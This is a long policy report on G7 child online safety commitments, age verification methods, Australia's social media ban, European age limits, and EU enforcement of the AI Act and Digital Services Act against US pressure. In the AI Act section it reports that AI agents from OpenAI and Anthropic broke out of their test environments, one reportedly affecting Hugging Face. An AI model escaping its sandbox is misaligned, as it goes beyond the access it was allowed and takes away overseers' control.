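The G7 ministers only "call on" companies to turn the principles into action, so companies can decline unless a national law requires them to act. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, described the result more ambitiously, saying that governments could now be "far more demanding" and leave platforms "no choice but to change their way of working", according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact*.

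### The leaders' call at Evian

The G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors*, published on 17 June 2026, defines minors as people under 18 but sets no minimum age for using any service. The leaders promised to work for a safe online experience "through all relevant tools", which permits a ban but does not call for one. They wanted companies to develop age assurance "according to respective jurisdictions, national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The leaders would have struggled to agree on a single age, since France was already pursuing a limit of 15 and Britain had announced one of 16 on the day the summit opened.

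The leaders were firmest about sexual abuse material, which they said companies "must" detect and remove. They wrote only that "it is important" for chatbot providers to apply protective default settings, parental controls and age assurance "in a timely manner". Their position on social media feeds was weaker than their ministers'. They wanted feeds to favour age-appropriate content, but left out the ministers' sentence against maximising minors' attention and said instead that features that do this "have raised concerns".

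The call also contains the sentence about "impartial evaluations and common standards" that Bitter took for a general agreement on AI, but their stated purpose is "to objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety". Such an evaluation could measure whether a chatbot encourages a depressed teenager to harm herself, but it would not test whether the same model can help someone attack a power grid.

All five partner countries supported the call, including Brazil and India, which did not endorse the statement containing the passage on frontier AI. The call was easy to support because it lets each government keep its own rules.

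### How platforms check age

Age assurance is any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Asking for a date of birth is the cheapest method and the easiest to defeat. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ruled out both this method and relying on a parent's consent in an assessment published on 29 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom To Issue Guidance* (2026). Ofcom found four methods that can reliably show whether someone is 16: matching a photo ID, estimating age from a face, using a digital identity service and asking a bank. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* notes that fewer methods work well at 16 than at 18.

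**Documents.** The user photographs a passport or driving licence and usually takes a selfie, which software compares with the picture on the document. This gives an exact date of birth if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. However, many 16- and 17-year-olds have no photo ID and would have to get one. The method also creates collections of documents that thieves want. Discord, a chat service, disclosed in October 2025 that an attacker who breached one of its contractors may have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor used the photos to review appeals about age.

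Face estimation software estimates a person's age from a selfie without needing a name. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that the average error on a common set of visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Newer systems may do better, but an error of that size matters near a limit of 16 because a 15-year-old can easily pass for 18. A platform can add a margin by accepting only faces that look 19 or older, but it then has to ask many 16- to 18-year-olds for a document, which brings back the privacy problem.

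Letting children retry an age check makes it more likely that they will wrongly pass. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance report by Australia's online safety regulator, found that some platforms let children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in ten, and each attempt were independent, that child would have a 41 percent chance of passing within five attempts.

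A trusted organisation, such as a government office or a bank, can check a user's date of birth once and put a signed digital credential, or token, on the user's phone. The phone can then prove to a platform that its owner is over 15 without revealing anything else, such as a name or birthday. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof. The European Commission wants to make such tools compulsory for opening accounts on many platforms, and Sheppard's *The EU Proposes Children's Online Safety Rules In EU KIDS Act* (2026) reports that the tools could not identify, track or profile users. Somebody still has to see a document or record at the start, and a platform cannot tell whether a child has borrowed an older brother's phone. The planned EU system has not yet faced millions of teenagers trying to get around it, so its error rate in everyday use is unknown.

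Platforms can also infer age from behaviour, such as what a user watches and whom they follow. TLT's *Determining User Age* (2026) explains that inference cannot keep a child out at the start, because the platform needs to observe a user for a while before it can estimate their age. Ofcom thinks inference could help find children who got past the first check.

Platforms cannot identify which users are children without checking adults too. Ofcom expects many adults to have to prove their age to keep their accounts, although platforms can rely on information they already hold if it is enough to establish age.

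### Australia's first results

Australian law requires platforms to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, eSafety, considers that the law covers ten services: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. A company that fails to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, and in June the government announced plans to double that maximum, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). Children and their parents face no penalty.

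Platforms told the regulator, eSafety, that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. By early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others. These figures overstate how many children were affected, because one child can have several accounts and may have stopped using some of them years ago. eSafety warns against using the figures to judge whether a platform has complied.

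eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), prepared with Stanford University's Social Media Lab, gives a better idea of what changed. It compares survey answers that children aged 10 to 15 and their parents gave before the ban with those they gave in March and April 2026.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
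| Children who used social media, with or without an account | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware that their child had recently used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |
| Parents who felt pressure to allow what other parents allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but according to eSafety's figures, the number using social media fell by only about a twentieth. Some children probably kept watching without logging in.

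Most of those who kept an account did not need a sophisticated workaround. Half (50.2 percent) said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1 percent had listed their age as 16 or over, and 18.2 percent said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Few had used a VPN, which hides a user's location, or had help from their parents. The 18.2 percent figure is not the technology's error rate, because it leaves out every child whom a platform correctly removed.

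An independent study found similar results. Luke Wolfenden of the University of Newcastle in Australia and his colleagues followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 percent of the under-16s still used a restricted platform every week. Wolfenden told the South Korean broadcaster SBS that only 66 percent had faced an age check, usually just a request to enter an age (정 and 신, *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?*).

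An earlier survey of 898 parents had produced more favorable results for the government, with the share who said their child had an account falling from 49.7 to 31.3 percent. But a third of parents in the later survey did not know about their child's recent use, so the children's own answers are probably more accurate.

The survey of children also has limits. Only about 1,000 pairs of parents and children took part in the follow-up, and eSafety (2026) recruited some of them from a panel that was not a random sample. The ban also started across Australia on the same day, so researchers could not compare these children with similar Australian children who were not subject to it.

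In March 2026, the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It hoped to decide on penalties by the middle of the year, but the investigations were still going on at the end of July. The results so far come from a ban that platforms enforce loosely, so they are much weaker evidence of what a well-enforced ban would do.

### Age limits in Europe and beyond

Kirton wrote in June that every G7 member had introduced measures to protect children online or was moving to do so, which is true only if "measures" is defined broadly. At the October ministers' meeting, for example, Japan's minister described efforts to improve digital literacy, while European governments were arguing about minimum ages.

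| Place | Age | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 16 | In force |
| United Kingdom | 16 | Government has announced a ban and is preparing the rules |
| France | 15 | Constitutional Council struck down the first law; government has drafted another |
| Denmark | 15 | Parties reached a political agreement in November 2025 |
| Greece | 15 | Parliament has passed a law that applies from 1 January 2027 |
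| Austria | 14 | European Commission has asked the government to wait 12 months |
| European Union | 13 and 15 | Commission has proposed a regulation |
| Morocco | 15 | Government has promised a law |

France's parliament voted on 21 July to ban children under 15 from social media. The ban would have applied to new accounts from 1 September and to existing ones from January 2027. On 14 August, the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck down the article containing it. Xinhua's *Le Conseil constitutionnel français censure l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that the council accepted the aim of protecting minors but found the ban too general. The article treated all platforms alike, whatever their features and dangers, and ignored differences between children. It also required every user to prove their age without saying clearly how platforms should check ages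 or protect users' privacy.

The government sent a new version of the law to Brussels on 14 September. According to Clubic's *Réseaux sociaux interdits aux mineurs*, it targets services with about ten addictive features, such as endless feeds, and parents could allow 13- and 14-year-olds to use these services. That answers the council's first objection fairly well. President Emmanuel Macron wants the law in place by spring 2027, but EU procedure may prevent that.

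On 17 September, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 EU member states. Its age limits would cover social networks and video-sharing services with risky features, such as contact with strangers and recommendations based on profiling. Children under 13 could not have an account. Parents could open a limited account for a 13- or 14-year-old, with no more than an hour's use a day. From 15, teenagers could open their own.

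The Commission also wants to require chatbot makers to avoid designs that encourage emotional dependence and to complete safety tests before launch. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* reports that companion and chatbot providers could face fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The proposal goes much further than the G7 leaders' wording, "it is important", and unlike the G7 texts, it would bind American companies that serve European users.

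The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. A journalist at a Commission briefing estimated that the ban could not apply before 2028, and a spokesman did not dispute it. Meanwhile, the Commission has asked governments to delay for 12 months any national laws that overlap with its own. Austria's vice-chancellor, Andreas Babler, objected that protecting children "is not something that can be pushed back" (translated). Italy, a G7 member, may face the same delay, as may Belgium and Slovenia. Greece does not, because the Commission finished reviewing its law before 17 September.

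Reports conflict on whether France also escapes. KultureGeek's *L'Europe freine l'interdiction des réseaux sociaux aux mineurs* groups France with Greece as countries whose review periods had ended, while Clubic says France's escape is not guaranteed. Clubic's account is more convincing for the new bill, because France sent it only three days before the Commission presented its own proposal.

**Denmark.** Parties with a majority in parliament agreed in November 2025 on a minimum age of 15, with parents able to permit use from 13. The Commission's proposal is very similar. The same cut-off determines whether Denmark can go ahead alone, since a Danish law whose review ended after 17 September would have to wait.

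The United Kingdom has left the EU and can set its own timetable. On 15 June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out its plan in *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026). The ban would cover Facebook, X, Instagram and YouTube but not messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms social media ban for under 16s*. A consultation drew more than 116,000 responses, and nine in ten parents backed a ban, though people who answer consultations tend to have strong views. The government intends to publish its first regulations before the end of 2026, and the age limit will not apply until they take effect.

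Le360's *Le gouvernement promet une loi interdisant l'accès aux réseaux sociaux* reports that Morocco's government promises, in its programme for 2026 to 2031, to keep children under 15 off social media and away from video games it considers dangerous. The government also plans to teach digital skills at school and give families parental controls, much as the G7 principles recommend.

### Whether social media harms children

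A study for the Australian government found that about 70 percent of social media users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content, more than half had been cyberbullied and about 14 percent had experienced grooming behaviour, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine. The figures do not measure how badly these experiences affected the children.

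In 2025, Amnesty International tested TikTok's feed with accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. Within 15 to 20 minutes, accounts that lingered on mental health videos received almost nothing else. After 45 minutes, some received videos that romanticised suicide, according to Le Taurillon's *Vers une interdiction des réseaux sociaux pour les mineurs dans l'Union européenne ?*. The test shows how quickly the feed can lead a troubled child to dangerous material, but it doesn't measure how many real children have that experience.

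Researchers disagree mainly about whether social media has caused the rise in mental illness among teenagers. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media and smartphones together caused the rise, and that girls have suffered most. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replied in *Nature* that hundreds of researchers had looked for the large effects Haidt described and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. She added that cause may run the other way, with young people who are already unhappy spending more time online.

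Reviews support Odgers's view that the average effect is small. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, note that reviews of the existing reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. But a small average can hide serious harm to a minority. Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, conclude that the danger depends less on hours of screen time than on how vulnerable a child is, what the child sees and whether use has become compulsive. If they are right, governments might achieve more by making platforms change their feeds than by setting an age limit.

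Haidt replies that a girl who quits Instagram by herself may feel worse because her friends are still there, but might feel better if they all left together. Studies of individual children cannot easily test this, but the Australian survey offers slight support. After three months, fewer children believed everyone their age was on social media, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3 to 36.3 percent.

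Nobody has yet shown that a ban improves children's mental health. Most children in the Australian survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65.4 percent said the restrictions had not affected them. This is unsurprising, because most of them were still using social media. *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that will question adolescents four times to look for effects on mental health and thinking. It will have the same difficulty detecting effects unless platforms start removing many more children.

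### Objections and the platforms' own proposals

The free expression objection has had the most legal success, since it helped to defeat the French law. Australia's High Court heard two challenges to the country's social media ban in early November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group in Sydney, argues that the ban violates the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Noah Jones, a teenager and former plaintiff, called it a "stepping stone" to censorship of future voters. Communications minister Anika Wells replied that the law protects a child's right "to be free from harm", according to *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News. The law is somewhat milder than its critics suggest, because it only forbids accounts. A 15-year-old can still follow a political debate on a public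 page but can't join in.

The privacy objection concerns adults as much as children. Cybernews' *UK social media ban could expand online age checks* quotes Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, calling the UK plan "a national ID system by the back door" that would end anonymity online. Ofcom and the UK's privacy regulator reply that companies can check ages lawfully and protect personal data. How much privacy users keep depends on the method, since a token that reveals only "over 16" preserves most of a user's anonymity, unlike a passport copy kept by the platform.

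Others fear that children will move to worse services. The Australian survey found small increases in the use of Pinterest, BeReal, Reddit and Kick, a livestreaming site, and children also used messaging and online games more often. Reddit and Kick are on the regulator's list, so part of this shift comes from a failure to enforce the ban. The drop in parents' awareness is more troubling, because a child who is not supposed to have an account may hesitate to tell a parent about a threatening message. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, concedes that "motivated children" will get around the limits and compares the limits to alcohol laws, which reduce underage drinking without ending it. The comparison is fair if the ban reduces use by more than it has so far in Australia.

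Companies have made objections and proposals that also suit their interests. Reddit, which brought the second High Court case, says it should not be grouped with the other platforms. Before the Australian ban, Google argued that children would watch YouTube without logging in and lose the parental controls attached to their accounts. The survey partly supports this, since use fell much less than account ownership. The KIDS Act would address most of Google's complaint by also applying protections to people who are not logged in, unless the platform had established that they were adults.

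Meta wants app stores to check ages and ask parents before a child under 16 downloads an app. A family would then prove a child's age once, instead of giving documents to a dozen companies. The plan would also shift the cost and much of the blame to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, and it would not cover a child who opens Instagram in a web browser. Ofcom found that app stores do not check ages consistently and could do more. The European Commission would require app stores to keep children from unsuitable apps, but it would still hold the platforms responsible for their own accounts.

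Critics want governments to regulate the platforms' design. Wolfenden told SBS that many social media features are highly addictive by design and that companies should have to offer suitable settings from the start. Australia's lower house has passed a bill that would require platforms to protect children from harmful features, including endless feeds, and from chatbots that foster emotional dependence. Such rules would still help the many children who get past an age limit.

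### France's scientific platform and the year-end review

At the ministers' meeting on 20 October, France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks minors face online. The ministers have yet to discuss how to launch it, Akinai reports. The five partner countries from Evian took part in this discussion, so the platform could include countries outside the G7 from the start. The proposal fits the G7 principles, in which ministers promised to define common research priorities.

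Such a platform would be most useful if it persuaded companies to share data. Researchers depend heavily on what children and parents remember, while platforms have records of what each account watched and for how long. The G7 texts, however, state only that sharing data "can improve" understanding and that policy "benefits from" it, and they do not require any company to share its data.

The leaders asked their digital ministers to assess progress "at the latest by the end of this year", but did not say what to measure or whether to publish the result. Ministers could meet that request by reporting only that they had met in October and heard France's proposal for a platform. A more demanding review would check whether each member's largest platforms had changed their default settings for minors, how many children age checks had wrongly let through, and whether feeds still recommended harmful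 videos to test accounts.

Researchers also need measurements from before an age limit takes effect, as the Australian researchers had. Britain still has time to collect them. Greece's law applies from 1 January.

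## EU law on AI and online platforms, and American opposition to it

The EU has binding rules for the most capable AI models and the largest online platforms, and can fine companies that break them, including those based abroad. American officials object that the EU censors speech, burdens American companies and applies its rules too far beyond its borders. They have responded with tariff threats, visa bans and a request to join a lawsuit. By early December 2026 this pressure had changed little in the laws already in force, but American reservations had weakened a G7 text on AI and energy.

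### How one market's law spreads

A foreign company has to follow EU law only for what it offers in the EU. But about 450 million people live there, and selling two versions of a product can cost more than following the stricter rule everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this spread of EU rules beyond the EU the "Brussels effect" in 2012. For example, after the EU required phones to have a common charging port, Apple put the port on new iPhones worldwide.

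The effect is strongest for things a company can't easily divide by country. A developer trains an AI model once, at great cost, and then sells access to it in many countries. If the developer satisfies the EU by testing whether the model can help someone make biological weapons, customers in Canada benefit from the same test.

Features are much easier to switch off by country. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones for months, until spring 2025, citing EU competition rules. The American publisher Steve Forbes complains in *Europe's attacks on US tech firms must stop* that European rules force companies to delay launches and remove features. When companies respond this way, Europeans bear much of the burden and the rule does not spread to other countries.

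Other governments can also copy the EU's laws, and *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that several already have. American officials therefore press governments outside the EU too. In April 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told Congress he hoped for "outcomes" on digital regulation from South Korea, Australia and the EU, according to The Korea Times' *USTR seeks ‘outcomes’ on digital regulation with S. Korea, Australia, EU* (2026).

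There is still little evidence that EU rules on AI are spreading outside the EU. Many organisations cited EU legislation in their first Hiroshima reports, but this does not show that they treat American users the way the EU requires them to treat European users.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since 2 August 2025. Anyone who offers such a model in the EU must document how it works, give information about it to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source developers are exempt from some of these requirements.

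Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The EU presumes that it does if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, or ten trillion trillion. The developer must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, and then:

- test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
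- protect the model and the computers that hold it.

The threshold is easy to apply but crude, because developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computing. The Commission can also designate models below it.

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that details how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers examine at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and they normally bring in outside evaluators. If a model is involved in a serious incident, they have to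 send a first report within five days of learning of it for a cybersecurity breach, or two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code, but no Chinese developer was on the first list. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Amazon and Mistral AI later missed their deadlines for the voluntary Hiroshima reports. They had more reason to sign the code than to file those reports, because the code helps them show they are obeying a law.

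### The Commission's first use of its powers

The Commission could not fine developers for breaking these rules during their first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, examine models, order developers to reduce risks, and restrict models or withdraw them from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers can be fined for giving the Commission misleading answers, while the Hiroshima process has no such penalty for its participants.

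The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored those models after release. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had broken out of their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture. The officials had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

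A legal duty to report gives the EU information that France could not get through the G7. But a company can't report an intrusion it has not noticed, so the duty's usefulness depends on how well the developer monitors for intrusions.

Several news reports called the requests an investigation, including IT之家's Chinese report *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*, which also mentions the maximum fine of 3 percent of global turnover. Virkkunen, however, described the requests as a first step and said that investigations were also possible.

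OpenAI and Anthropic may have a good defence. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the rules begin to apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, which he said happened with Hugging Face. The official's reading makes practical sense, since a real break-in harms the victim just as much if it began as a test. However, a judge might find that the model was still not "on the market", which would leave the EU with the least power over a model at the stage when its developer knows least about it.

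### How the Digital Services Act works

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online services from small forums to the largest social networks. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they have to assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to minors. They must take reasonable steps to reduce these risks and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance. The Commission can fine them up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

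The Commission opened proceedings against AliExpress, a Chinese-owned online marketplace, in March 2024, issued preliminary findings in June 2025 and fined the company €550 million on 20 July 2026. According to Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures*, the Commission found that AliExpress had not realistically compared the number of its human moderators with their workload and had overlooked how its own recommendations and advertising promoted illegal products. It also found that the company had judged its success by a single measure that did not show whether banned listings reappeared.

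AliExpress's countermeasures were also weak. Counterfeits, unsafe toys and dangerous cosmetics stayed on sale for weeks after someone flagged them, and penalized sellers kept trading. The company had until 20 October to submit a plan for fixing these problems. National regulators then had a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide. If AliExpress does not carry out the final plan, it faces recurring penalties on top of the fine.

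The officials tested the marketplace themselves and used the results as evidence. Nobody checks the Hiroshima reports this way. But the case took 28 months, a long time in a business where a new product can reach millions of people in weeks.

By late July 2026 the Commission had issued three fines under the DSA:

| Platform | Date | Fine | Main failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2025 | €120 million | Misleading blue checkmarks, and barriers to examining its advertising and public data |
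| Temu | May 2026 | €200 million | Poor assessment of the risk of illegal products |
| AliExpress | July 2026 | €550 million | Poor assessment and reduction of the same risk |

The details of the Temu fine come from Mondaq's *European Commission Fines AliExpress €550million, Emphasising E-commerce Platforms' Responsibilities To Consumers*. Temu is also Chinese-owned, so Chinese-owned marketplaces account for 86 percent of the total.

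### Censorship, cost and reach

US vice president JD Vance set out the American case at the Paris AI summit on 11 February 2025. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, and said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He also attacked European rules on misinformation, arguing that protecting a child from a predator online was very different from keeping an adult away from an opinion the government disliked.

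The censorship argument has some basis in the DSA. Platforms must consider risks to elections and public debate, which are hard to define, and a company facing a fine of 6 percent of turnover may remove lawful posts to be safe. Supporters answer that the DSA does not define new kinds of illegal speech, and that users can demand reasons and appeal when a platform removes their posts.

The X case is a poor example of censorship because none of the three violations concerned a failure to delete posts. Vance, however, wrote that the Commission was punishing X "for not engaging in censorship", according to International Business Times' *US Justice Department Formally Joins Musk's Legal Fight*. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that X gave paying users a badge that had once meant a verified identity. X's reviewers spent an average of 53 to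 79 seconds on each application.

David Sacks, then a White House official, compared European rules to a "digital speed trap" and said fines worked like a tariff on American companies, according to The Indian Express's *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). ITIF focuses on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a separate law that restricts how the largest digital companies treat competitors. Five of the seven companies the DMA covers are American, and ITIF argues that they bear global costs and lose business opportunities.

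France's Europe minister, Benjamin Haddad, lent support to this argument in September. He called €4.6 billion from Google fines "a new source of revenue" (translated) that should reduce what member states pay into the EU budget, as quoted in CursDeGuvernare's *Ambasadorul SUA avertizează UE cu privire la ”represalii devastatoare*.

TecnoAndroid's *Le multe del DSA hanno irrigidito il confronto tra USA e UE* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier answered the charge of discrimination by saying the EU applies its rules evenly. The DSA fines support his claim. The DMA is less clear, because its criteria are based on size, not nationality, but most of the companies that meet them are American. That alone does not prove discrimination, since American companies dominate these markets, but it does mean that they bear most of the burden of European policy.

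The third argument concerns jurisdiction. According to Lee's *US government seeks to join Elon Musk in challenge against EU’s fine*, the US Justice Department says the Commission tried "to reach American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The Commission addressed its decision to X's European company, two holding companies above it and Elon Musk himself. It borrowed the reasoning for this from competition law, which presumes that whoever owns all of a company's shares controls it.

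The American objection is weak when applied to X's European company, because that company serves users in the EU. It is stronger when applied to Musk, whom the Commission made personally answerable because he controls X. Americans also worry that a platform might change its rules worldwide to satisfy EU regulators. The DSA does not require that, but the Brussels effect would predict it if separate rules were expensive to run.

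### Tariff threats, visa bans and a court filing

In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU continued what it called discrimination. It named DHL, SAP and Mistral AI, among others, as companies that had long enjoyed free access to the American market (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). The threat to Mistral AI matters more to France than the threat to DHL, because France has few other candidates for a frontier AI laboratory.

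A week later, on 23 December, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. They included Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the heads of organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans, which could discourage researchers. Alexandre Alaphilippe of EU DisinfoLab, a Brussels research group, notes that the Commission relied on evidence from civil society organisations in the X case (Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*).

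The trade dispute escalated in July 2026. Foo (2026) reports in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* that 25 members of Congress asked President Donald Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into European tech rules. Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. Greer said the EU's actions had created uncertainty about the trade deal Trump and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen reached at Turnberry, Scotland, in 2025. The deal capped most American tariffs on EU goods at 15 percent but left the dispute over digital rules unresolved, according to Bade in *Trump droht der EU mit weiteren Zöllen*.

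Trump then announced that the United States would "immediately initiate" an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unfair. He demanded that the EU reverse its fines and claimed that Apple alone had paid $15 billion. MyJoyOnline's *Trump vows to investigate EU over fining of US tech companies*, a BBC report, could not establish where his figures came from.

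In early August an American trade official told Politico that the investigation would start soon. It appears not to have begun by 28 November, when Townhall's opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to open it formally. Politico wrote that it would probably conflict with the Turnberry deal, which may be one reason for the delay.

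Washington has separately proposed new tariffs on European goods, arguing that governments support too much manufacturing capacity. The tariffs would reach 15 percent, or 20 percent if American officials find talks or existing commitments unsatisfactory (The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026)). The higher rate could let those officials press the EU on its digital rules without opening an investigation into them.

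American officials tried two other approaches in the autumn. On 24 September the Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's appeal. The judges must first decide whether the United States has enough of a legal interest in the case. In October the administration warned that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The court filing is the more conventional approach because European judges can test the American argument and annul the fine if they agree with it.

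### What the pressure changed

The Commission says publicly that its legislation is not up for negotiation. This position still leaves room for compromise, because officials can enforce a law slowly or ask the European Parliament and member states to amend it.

Amendments to the EU's AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The amendments also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, as The National Law Review reported in July.

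American pressure probably helped the case for delay, but it was not the main cause. In July 2025, European companies including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI had publicly asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed were late. The Commission also kept to its timetable for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules affect American laboratories most, so a concession to Washington would more likely have delayed them.

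The Commission also continued to enforce the DSA against platforms. In November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had breached the act (European Commission (2026)), and it has issued another against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*). Neither finding is final, and both companies can respond.

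The Commission may have become quieter about enforcing the DSA. It announced its first DSA fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon and did not publish the decision. Republicans in the US House released the document in January. When EU DisinfoLab asked why the Commission had not published it, officials said that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate. Alaphilippe regrets the silence because the text would have helped rebut the claim of censorship. The Commission may have acted out of fear of Washington or ordinary legal caution.

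Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, told Politico that the Commission was buying time through dialogue while avoiding anything legally binding. This approach has worked reasonably well so far. The EU's clearest digital concession did not change any existing law. In the 2025 trade deal, the EU promised not to introduce fees that American companies would pay to European telecoms networks. Even that promise may not hold, since a parliamentary committee took up amendments in November that could allow such fees, according to Townhall.

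Within the G7, American officials can change a text without threatening anyone, because the other members need their agreement. In the negotiations that ended on 29 May 2026, France wanted the digital ministers to commit to making data centres more sustainable. American reservations made the declaration less ambitious, according to Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online*. Ministers acknowledged that AI would put increasing pressure on electricity grids and that data centres were using more energy and natural resources, but did not commit to limits.

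Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, still called this a "huge step", because at the start of the talks the Americans had not accepted that the subject needed discussion. She also conceded that expecting precise action from them would be "highly ambitious", Dawn reported. Ministers agreed much more readily on protecting minors, the one kind of online regulation that Vance had defended in Paris.

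## Whether G7 promises are kept, and what made earlier ones hold

The G7 Research Group puts members' average compliance with their digital and AI promises at 74 percent, and at 91 percent for those it assessed from the 2025 Kananaskis summit. These scores measure whether governments did what they promised, but not whether the G7 caused them to. Two older G7 initiatives had clearer effects. The Missile Technology Control Regime (1987) made missile parts harder to buy, and the Financial Action Task Force (1989) made it costly for countries to ignore its rules on money laundering. Frontier AI meets only some of the conditions that helped these two initiatives succeed.

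### How the Research Group scores a promise

The group has reported on compliance every year since 1996. Its volunteers choose about 20 commitments from each summit, then search official documents and news reports for what each member did about them before the next summit. They count the EU as an eighth member.

The rules are in the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). A member gets +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against the promise. Analysts average the scores and convert the result:

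percentage = (average + 1) / 2 × 100

An average of +0.82 therefore becomes 1.82 / 2 × 100, or 91 percent. The manual lists +0.82 and 91 percent together in a table of G20 results from 2020.

The G7 would score 50 percent if every member kept every promise only partially. A score of 74 percent corresponds to an average of +0.48, about midway between partial and full compliance.

### What is behind the 74 and 91 percent

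Kirton uses these figures to call the G7 a "proven performer" in governing AI and quantum technology:

| Commitments assessed | All members | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and AI, all summits | 74% | 76% |
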